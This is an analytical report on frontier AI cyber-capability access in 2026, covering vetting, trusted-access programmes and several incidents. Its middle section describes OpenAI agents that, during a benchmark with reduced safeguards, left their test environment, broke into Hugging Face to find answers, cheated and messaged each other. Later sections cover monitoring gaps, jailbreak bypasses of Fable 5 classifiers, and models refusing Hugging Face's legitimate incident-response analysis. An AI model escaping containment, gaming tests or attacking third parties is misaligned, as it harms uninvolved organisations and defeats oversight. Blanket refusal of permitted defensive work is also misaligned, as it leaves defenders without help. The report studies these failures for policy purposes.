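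OpenAI recommends running agents in isolated environments, with written limits on which systems they may access and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen. In August it "strongly" encouraged customers to use the reviewer but did not require it. The identity controls are mostly compulsory, but many of the controls on the model's behaviour depend on customers setting them up properly.

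### Wide verified access or a short list of partners

OpenAI argued in April that developers shouldn't choose the defenders, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves." It prefers objective criteria, such as verified identity and evidence of how someone uses the model, and wants to automate more of the decisions over time. OpenAI made "Democratizing cyber defense" the first of five pillars in its action plan that month.

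This approach has several advantages over a partner list, which favours organisations that the developer already knows and that tend to have good security teams. Much widely used software comes from people who would never appear on such a list. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the year's new code. Independent researchers also find many flaws, and they can apply to OpenAI as individuals. Published criteria help rejected applicants to object and make it harder for a developer to turn away a competitor without giving a reason.

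Price can keep eligible defenders from using GPT-6 Cyber, which costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, only slightly less than Mythos Preview. To address this, OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, ten times the credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* page, state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, charities and open-source maintainers can register their interest. OpenAI plans to extend the offer to partner countries. It had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help, to states and utilities affected by attacks on US water systems.

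That is a serious attempt to reach defenders whom a short list would miss, but credits only pay for using a model. At the Linux run's cost per flaw, $1 billion would pay for nearly 800,000 validated findings, many times more than small utilities and volunteer maintainers could handle. The technical help that came with the water offer may be worth more to them than the credits.

The case for a short list rests largely on the lower chance that any customer will misuse the model or let someone else do so. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every thousand approved customers is dishonest or loses control of an account. The chance of at least one such case is about 5% with 50 customers and over 99% with 5,000. This overstates the difference, since a large partner may have hundreds of employees using the model, each of whom is a possible source of a leak. But the developer can know 50 organisations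 well, check their security before giving them access, and ask questions when something looks odd. It can also choose organisations that are able to fix what they find.

The harm a criminal could do with an approved account depends on the model. With Blue access, Sol's training still blocks almost all of the most dangerous requests, so a developer can reasonably approve thousands of users and expect to catch some bad ones later. GPT-5.6-Cyber would give the criminal an answer 95% of the time, so a single compromised account could do serious harm before anyone noticed. This makes the case for approving only a small number of users much stronger.

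OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. It first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group because the model was more permissive, and wrote that models it had explicitly trained for cybersecurity needed tighter controls. It also released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group first. Anthropic has moved towards wider access, going from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then to three access tiers in October. A week earlier, Google had offered Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. All three companies now give their least restricted models to relatively few customers, and OpenAI differs mainly in how quickly it widens the group. In November it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in the Red tier, three months after launch. It planned to do the same within weeks for GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated as more dangerous.

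## The Hugging Face intrusion during a benchmark test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, which tests their ability to turn known flaws into exploits. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's identity checks and hardware keys are meant to keep dangerous models away from the wrong customers, but no customer was involved in this intrusion.

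### What happened in July

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
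| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and traces the intrusion to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, adds that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging platform. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

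The damage could have been much worse. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded accomplished nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only as simulation requests.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion well before OpenAI did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the disclosure on 16 July, unaware that its own models were responsible. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection four days later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that the company already had. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. The people who handled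 the 5 July incident didn't know how significant the agents' messages were.

### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the intrusion. Some were probably impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI found that some of the agents' strategies became riskier as the agents used more reasoning effort.

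Most of the agents had already obtained the secret value for their task by cheating. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which explains that a success counts only if the agent used the assigned flaw, and they warned the others that the value alone might not be enough. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face for days in search of a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the intrusion didn't raise any agent's score.

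OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. In one example, an agent told to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. That was an ordinary programming task, so a lab could teach a model to cheat without training it to attack. Exploit skill makes cheating far more dangerous because it lets a model look for answers in many more places.

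The intrusion is hard to blame directly on competition for top scores. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model, so no product launch depended on its result. Competition may still matter indirectly, since labs that compete on a test have a reason to run it often and with a lot of computing power.

### Whether the safeguards had to be off

OpenAI defends testing with reduced safeguards by saying it needs to know a model's maximum ability before it can decide what protection the model requires. Its first statement says it ran the test without its usual classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.5 scored zero with filters on, and a developer could not tell from that score what someone could get from the model by stealing or jailbreaking it.

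This is a good reason to switch off refusals and classifiers, but it doesn't justify leaving the test unwatched. A monitor can alert a person when an agent starts attacking the wrong target without lowering the agent's score on the intended one. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

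OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from the incident. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. Testing with that setup may be less useful, though, since it might also hide some of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

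OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also isolating its test systems more strictly and training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a substantial burden for a company racing its competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is doing the monitoring.

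The problem extends beyond one company and one test. Liu reports that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its model tests in July. In early August the UK AI Security Institute said that recent models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine cyber evaluation. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about its models' behaviour during training and testing. Some cases involved bypassing security controls, while others were closer to spam, with agents posting on other people's websites.

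Vetting customers would not have prevented the intrusion. Under the defensive justification, the developer is the safe party and decides whom to trust with the model. But organisations harmed by a test never agreed to take part and may not know it is happening. Developers can't simply stop testing, because better safeguards depend on measuring offensive ability. They can treat the test itself as dangerous and put containment and monitoring in place before it starts.

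### A prototype that was never for sale

The model that led the intrusion was an internal research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. The company says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted researchers' access to it. Trusted access and staged launches control who can use a model once a developer releases it, so they didn't apply to this one.

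GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that same month, also took part. OpenAI's assurance that the intrusion involved no models "planned for upcoming release" therefore rules out less than it seems to. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied the private evaluation data, although the prototype carried out most of the intrusion. The public version of Sol had safeguards that OpenAI left off in the test, so a model that was reasonably safe to sell was still dangerous inside the company.

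OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers development, but its strictest rules begin at the Critical level. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts thought the intrusion showed Critical ability, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. The models found and used zero-days without human direction. It is less clear whether that was enough for a Critical rating, because both of the framework's conditions involve hardened targets, and the agents' main targets were OpenAI's own research network and Hugging Face.

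Relying on thresholds can mean that strict containment comes too late. A developer tests a model to find out which level it has reached, and the result determines how carefully the developer must contain it, but in July the harm occurred during the test. A safer policy would assume that a new frontier model is Critical until tests show otherwise. OpenAI's new monitoring rule is a step in that direction because it depends on a model's general capability, which a lab can estimate before running a cyber test.

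### The victim's refused requests

After detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had done. It says it first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

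The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. A business without the hardware or staff to run a large model might not have had this option.

The disclosure didn't name the models that refused. Forlini later reported, from Hugging Face's fuller account, that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". OpenAI announced in its 21 July statement that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, but this came only after the intrusion. Earlier admission would have given Hugging Face another model to try, though it wouldn't have changed Anthropic's refusals. To be sure of having help, a defender would need approval from several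 developers before it knew that anyone would attack it.

This incident is awkward for vetted access programmes because they are supposed to reach organisations like Hugging Face, which has skilled staff and supports many AI developers who depend on it. Its staff only wanted a model to read attack code and explain what the code had done, which is much less useful to a criminal than writing new exploits. Developers could offer that kind of help fairly widely and give victims of attacks a quick way to get approval. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier now covers such work, but organisations still have to apply for it.

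### Broader access or slower development

Hugging Face's disclosure concluded from the refusals that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident, but said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He argued that attackers already use agents without guardrails, and that open-source models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences.

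David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly said that guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, also thought that restrictions meant to make people safer might be having the opposite effect.

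The incident supports part of this argument by showing that refusals can obstruct a legitimate defender responding to an intrusion. It is much weaker evidence about attackers. When Delangue gave that interview, the day before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the intruder was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The models were in fact OpenAI's, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards itself. Hugging Face also makes its money from open models. Platformer points out that a company can suspend a customer who misuses a closed model but has no such option once anyone can download the model.

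Wider access would have helped Hugging Face investigate the intrusion but not prevent it. People who wanted stricter limits on development were more concerned with what caused it. In late July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, but doesn't ask for an immediate pause. The signatories argue that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, as in the game between two labs.

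The statement is mainly about AI systems that do AI research, although *模型失控引发监管讨论升级，超千名从业者联名签署公开信* (Zhang, 2026) linked it to the intrusion. Dawn Song, one of the signatories, cited CyberGym and ExploitGym as evidence of how quickly the danger was growing. OpenAI slowed down by itself for a while, but this followed a very public failure, and few labs would want to wait for such a failure before slowing down.

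The AI Kill Switch Act, which some members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require an emergency shutdown for any AI system that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Huxiu's *AI越狱、硅谷慌了，人类到底在害怕什么？* (2026). A shutdown requirement alone would have done little to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI could have stopped its test at any point that weekend but didn't know that it needed to.

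Independent investigation might do more to prevent a repeat. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants outside investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis of the July incident. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period began more than a month after OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs.

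## Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview and the limits of vetting

In April 2026, people whom Anthropic had never approved to use Claude Mythos Preview began using it on the day the company announced it. Anthropic learned of this about two weeks later. The incident is better evidence of whether developers can limit restricted models to the intended users than the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved no customers and so can't answer that question. It is relevant to premise 3 of the defensive justification, that a developer can tell defenders from attackers, and even more to premise 4, that access stays with those approved and that they use it as approved.

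### Two weeks of unnoticed use

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the news on 21 April that a handful of people had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April. They belonged to a private online forum devoted to finding out about unreleased models. One of them had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and the group got in through a contractor's environment. According to an extract from the article on Slashdot, a member said that the group wanted to play with new models and had no wish to cause damage. The group had avoided cybersecurity tasks and used the model for things like building simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

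The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that it had access. The evidence about its purpose is weaker because it comes from a member of the group. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its core systems were affected or that access had spread beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

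More details came out on 14 August in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an account of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the relevant part. In April an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which supply people to rate and correct a model's answers, were using models outside their assigned work. They had had access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had reached customer data or taken the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the dates, the model and the involvement of contractors match.

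The ninety-minute response was fast, but Anthropic's own monitoring had missed the access for two weeks. A classifier that screens for attacks would not flag someone building websites. A simpler check that compared Mythos Preview's users with a list of those allowed to use it might have caught the group on the first day.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. That is a reasonable worry about any large programme, though this leak came through a contractor and apparently not through one of those companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The April incident is no evidence of that, but according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's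 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's protections for its model weights aren't designed to stop states armed with new zero-day exploits, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet do so.

Meanwhile, some obvious defenders were still waiting for access. The group had the model before CISA, the agency that helps protect US civilian government networks, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026).

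### Access that spreads beyond the approved user

A developer can vet every customer carefully and still lose control of a model in four ways. Unapproved people can gain access, as they did in April. A thief can take over an approved account, an approved professional can turn to crime, and a trusted customer can have an offensive mission of its own.

Leaks are hard to prevent partly because customers aren't the only people who use a model. Outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 people who worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms in the eleven months to April. The *Risk Report* concedes that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers, and that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them.

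During those eleven months, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons weren't running on the platforms. The setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. The lapse concerned biology, not hacking, but the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview were working on the same platforms. Anthropic thinks discovering the lapse makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

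The harm from a leak can also continue after access is cut off. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) worried most that the contractors might have used Mythos Preview for distillation, or training another model on its answers. Nothing published shows that they did. If they had, the other model would have kept what it learned even after the contractors lost access.

### Stolen accounts

In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use the evaluator METR's access to AI models. METR (2026) says the key covered only public models and that it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But they used about $600,000 worth of credits before anyone stopped them. The Stack reports that METR had free access, so it didn't notice the theft through a bill or an exhausted budget. Its staff were also used to seeing errors about heavy usage because they ran such large evaluations.

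METR is the kind of organisation a developer would readily approve, and it employs people who think about AI misuse for a living. A stricter check on METR's identity or intentions would have made no difference, but a spending limit would have helped, as would sending alerts to someone who wasn't used to ignoring them.

Other thieves have used stolen access for attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole several customers' keys to AI services. Anthropic suspects they have links to the extortion group ShinyHunters. They used one key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the developer to come from a paying customer with a good record.

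### Professionals who turned to crime

Two recent US prosecutions, neither involving a restricted AI model, show that people with excellent credentials can become attackers. In December 2025 Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin pleaded guilty to conspiring to extort American companies with ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Goldberg had managed incident response at a security firm, helping companies recover from intrusions, and Martin had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. One of the companies they attacked in 2023 paid about $1.2 million.

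Peter Williams had even stronger credentials. He was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said that over about three years he had taken at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker for promised payments of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

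All three would probably have passed an identity check, and their employers could have vouched for them. Their cases show that a professional record is an imperfect guide to what someone will do next. Prosecutions don't measure how common insider crime is, because they cover only people who get caught.

Criminals can build a record as defenders while committing crimes. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker could have offered those rewards as proof of legitimate security research.

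### Customers with an offensive mission

Intelligence and military agencies can meet almost every condition in a vetting process. They can prove who they are, they protect important systems, and they often have better security than a private company. Many of them also break into foreign computers as part of their job, which the label "vetted defender" leaves out even when the agency has not deceived the developer.

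The reported government uses of Mythos are defensive. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes the finding to a US official. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) says the government was searching its own systems for weaknesses. Commenters on Slashdot wrote in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) already had access, but anonymous comments are weak evidence. The military's position was unsettled at the time. The Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, Anthropic was suing over the blacklisting, and President Trump had just called a deal with the Pentagon "possible".

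The best documented example of this kind of conflict predates these models. The NSA, which both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, kept a Microsoft Windows exploit called EternalBlue for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. Someone obtained it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a fix. In May, the WannaCry ransomware attack used it to hit hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in English hospitals.

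The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own operations. An agency may keep one lawfully and for good reasons. But premise 5 requires that defenders fix the flaws before the ability spreads, and a secret flaw stays unfixed for everybody. A developer that sells an agency a tool that finds hundreds of flaws can't assume the software's makers will hear about them.

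### Matching controls to failures

| Failure | Controls that address it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Access leaks to people nobody approved | A list of permitted users for each model, covering contractors and employees as well as customers | People who need the model for their work and misuse it |
| A thief takes over an approved account | Hardware keys, approved networks, spending limits, alerts about unusual activity | A thief already working inside the customer's network |
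| An approved professional turns to crime | Proof of permission for each target, a second person's approval for exploits, logs the employer can check | Exploits that someone builds for a legitimate job and later sells |
| A customer has an offensive mission | Contract terms, a duty to report flaws to the software's maker, refusal to sell | Secret operations that the developer can't observe |

OpenAI's hardware keys and network restrictions address theft, but would do little about a dishonest employee who logs in normally. Requiring proof of the target's permission would help with that. Goldberg and Martin attacked companies that hadn't hired them, so a model that worked only on registered targets would have been much less useful to them. Security firms could register each client before starting work, though this would slow them down in an emergency.

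Williams would have been harder to catch through monitoring. Trenchant's ordinary business was developing exploits, so a monitor would have had little reason to flag that work. His crime was selling the exploits, which he did where no AI developer could have seen it. Closing a user's account also doesn't retrieve exploits that have already been copied out of the system.

Government customers are hard to control for a different reason. A developer can require them by contract to report flaws, but it can hardly audit a classified network to check that they comply. It could offer governments a service that searches only their own code, which would preserve much of the defensive value, but an agency that also wanted offensive abilities might then buy them from a rival.

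### Ten expected cases a year

Suppose that 200 organisations have access to a restricted model, which is about the size Glasswing reached in June, and that each has 50 users. Suppose also that each user has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The expected number of cases is

200 × 50 × 0.001 = 10 per year.

If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000. The 0.1% rate is only an illustration. No developer appears to have published how many vetted accounts it has banned for misuse, so outsiders have no better figure. Even if the true rate were ten times lower, there would still be about one case a year on average.

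The harm from these cases depends on both the number of cases and how long each one lasts. If misuse typically lasts 21 days, about as long as the criminals in Anthropic's report used their stolen key, ten cases would give attackers 210 days of access in total. Suppose that two of the ten users meant harm when they applied, and that the other eight cases come from theft or from people who turned to crime later.

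| Controls | Cases per year | Days before the developer stops each one | Total days of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 21 | 210 |
| A perfect entry check | 8 | 21 | 168 |
| Monitoring that works within two days | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 2 | 16 |

A perfect entry check removes a fifth of the misuse, and fairly good monitoring removes about nine-tenths. The split between misuse by applicants and misuse that arises later is a guess, but monitoring would still remove more under most plausible splits, because an entry check happens once and people have access for months.

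Daily spending limits on each account reduce what an attacker can do. METR's attackers used $600,000. If their key had given them access to a restricted model, that would have paid for roughly 470 flaws at the cost per flaw of OpenAI's Linux run, about $1,270. With a limit of $2,000 a day and monitoring that stopped them within two days, they could have spent only $4,000, enough for about three flaws. A researcher with a large legitimate project could ask for a higher limit.

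Limits also make distillation harder. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one involving roughly 10,000 or more records of a model's work. Someone with two weeks of access would need more than 700 a day, far more than most individual users have reason to produce.

Counting days overstates the benefit of monitoring, because harm doesn't build up evenly. An attacker who wants one exploit for one target might get it on the first afternoon, and a warning two days later would come too late. For the most dangerous requests, a developer would need to require approval before the model acts. The table also understates the value of entry checks. Without them, the misuse rate would be far above 0.1% and monitors would have many more suspicious accounts to investigate. But once a developer has reliably established who its customers are, further vetting is unlikely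 to improve safety as much as monitoring what they do with the model.

Monitoring has drawbacks, mainly for privacy. An attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless, and Anthropic caught several hijacked accounts only by examining their requests together over time. It therefore plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, long enough to cover both the April leak and the three weeks that criminals had the stolen key. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This could suit customers with confidential work, if the monitoring can still connect requests made weeks apart.

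### How far premises 3 and 4 hold

Premise 3 is partly true. Vetting keeps out people who can't show any legitimate reason for access. It can't identify a professional who will commit a crime next year, and it offers no good way to handle an agency that both defends and attacks. Vetting is therefore useful for deciding whom to admit first, but it is a poor reason to relax precautions once they have access.

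Premise 4 is false in the form that a strict restriction requires, because access to Mythos Preview leaked on the first day. The developers could still defend a weaker version, in which leaks are few and end before they do much harm. The April incident fits this version reasonably well, though mostly because the people involved seem to have been curious rather than malicious.

Anthropic's September report also gives the weaker version some support. Only one of the cases it describes, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Mythos-class models or Fable, and it was a case of distillation. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those models, but this finding covers only what it detected, and in April it needed a tip from outside. Developers could make the claim much easier to judge by publishing how many vetted accounts they suspend each year, why, and how long the misuse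 went undetected.

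## The public release of Claude Fable 5 and the US export order

Someone who steals an approved account can ask a restricted model for almost anything. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a safeguard that depends mainly on what people ask for rather than who they are. This allowed it to start selling Claude Fable 5, a model at least as strong as Mythos Preview, to the general public on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone for almost three weeks.

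### One model under two names

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. More than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus. Mythos 5 doesn't have the cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing. Both versions cost 60% less than Mythos Preview.

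After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block and allow.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
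| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Security professionals lose a good deal under these rules. Penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, do much of their work in the high-risk category. A water company can't use Fable 5 to test its own control equipment for weaknesses. Blocking exploit development also removes the ability to prove that a suspected flaw is real, which was probably Mythos Preview's main advantage for defenders. Fable 5 may still look for flaws that other models can find, but defenders could use those models instead.

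Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless requests. It sets the classifiers to stop anything that doesn't look clearly safe, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. For example, if 100 in every million requests were harmful, a classifier that caught 99% of those but also blocked 1% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

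The models can refuse work that Anthropic intends to allow. Its list counts log analysis and incident response as benign, but Fable 5 and Opus refused much of that help when Hugging Face needed it in July.

### Restricting requests instead of people

Under Glasswing, only approved organisations could use the model, and they had access to nearly all of its abilities. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but Anthropic withholds the same dangerous abilities from all users. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to work out what an unknown user intends, and a criminal who steals a Fable 5 account gains no abilities that they couldn't get by buying access.

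But a public model is much more exposed. Anyone who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first needed access, whereas any Fable 5 subscriber can try to bypass the classifiers and share a method that works. Anthropic worried most about a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. An outside bug bounty produced none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that its monitoring can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

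Blocking requests also costs a developer much less than withholding a model. Anthropic turned away nearly all potential customers for Mythos Preview, but with Fable 5 it lost only the business of people whose work it blocked. It spent money on the safeguards and, in the month before launch, doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Still, it was selling a model of the same class nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so Fable 5 is weaker evidence of a race to the top than the restriction on Mythos Preview was.

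### From release to withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
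| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide with a new classifier |

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, its cloud division was a Glasswing launch partner, and it supplied Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models.

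The investment makes Amazon's warning more credible, since Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered. It is unclear whether Jassy expected a ban. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials with complaints on that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White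 House to shut down*).

The order, which arrived that evening, required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off Americans as well. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

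The order's legal basis was doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that it relied on powers not designed for models used over the internet. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department had no control category for the weights of such models. A Biden-era rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

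### How serious the bypass was

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says this was routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

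Officials reasoned that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reported. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic told the outlet that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

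Anthropic measured how much this bypass helped an attacker, which seems to have been very little. Officials were worried about how much the next one might help, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model as capable as Mythos 5. That worry was reasonable, but it applied just as much before the launch. Anthropic had notified the government of its plans several times, according to a source close to the company, and the government hadn't objected. Anthropic also warned at launch that some jailbreaks would probably get through.

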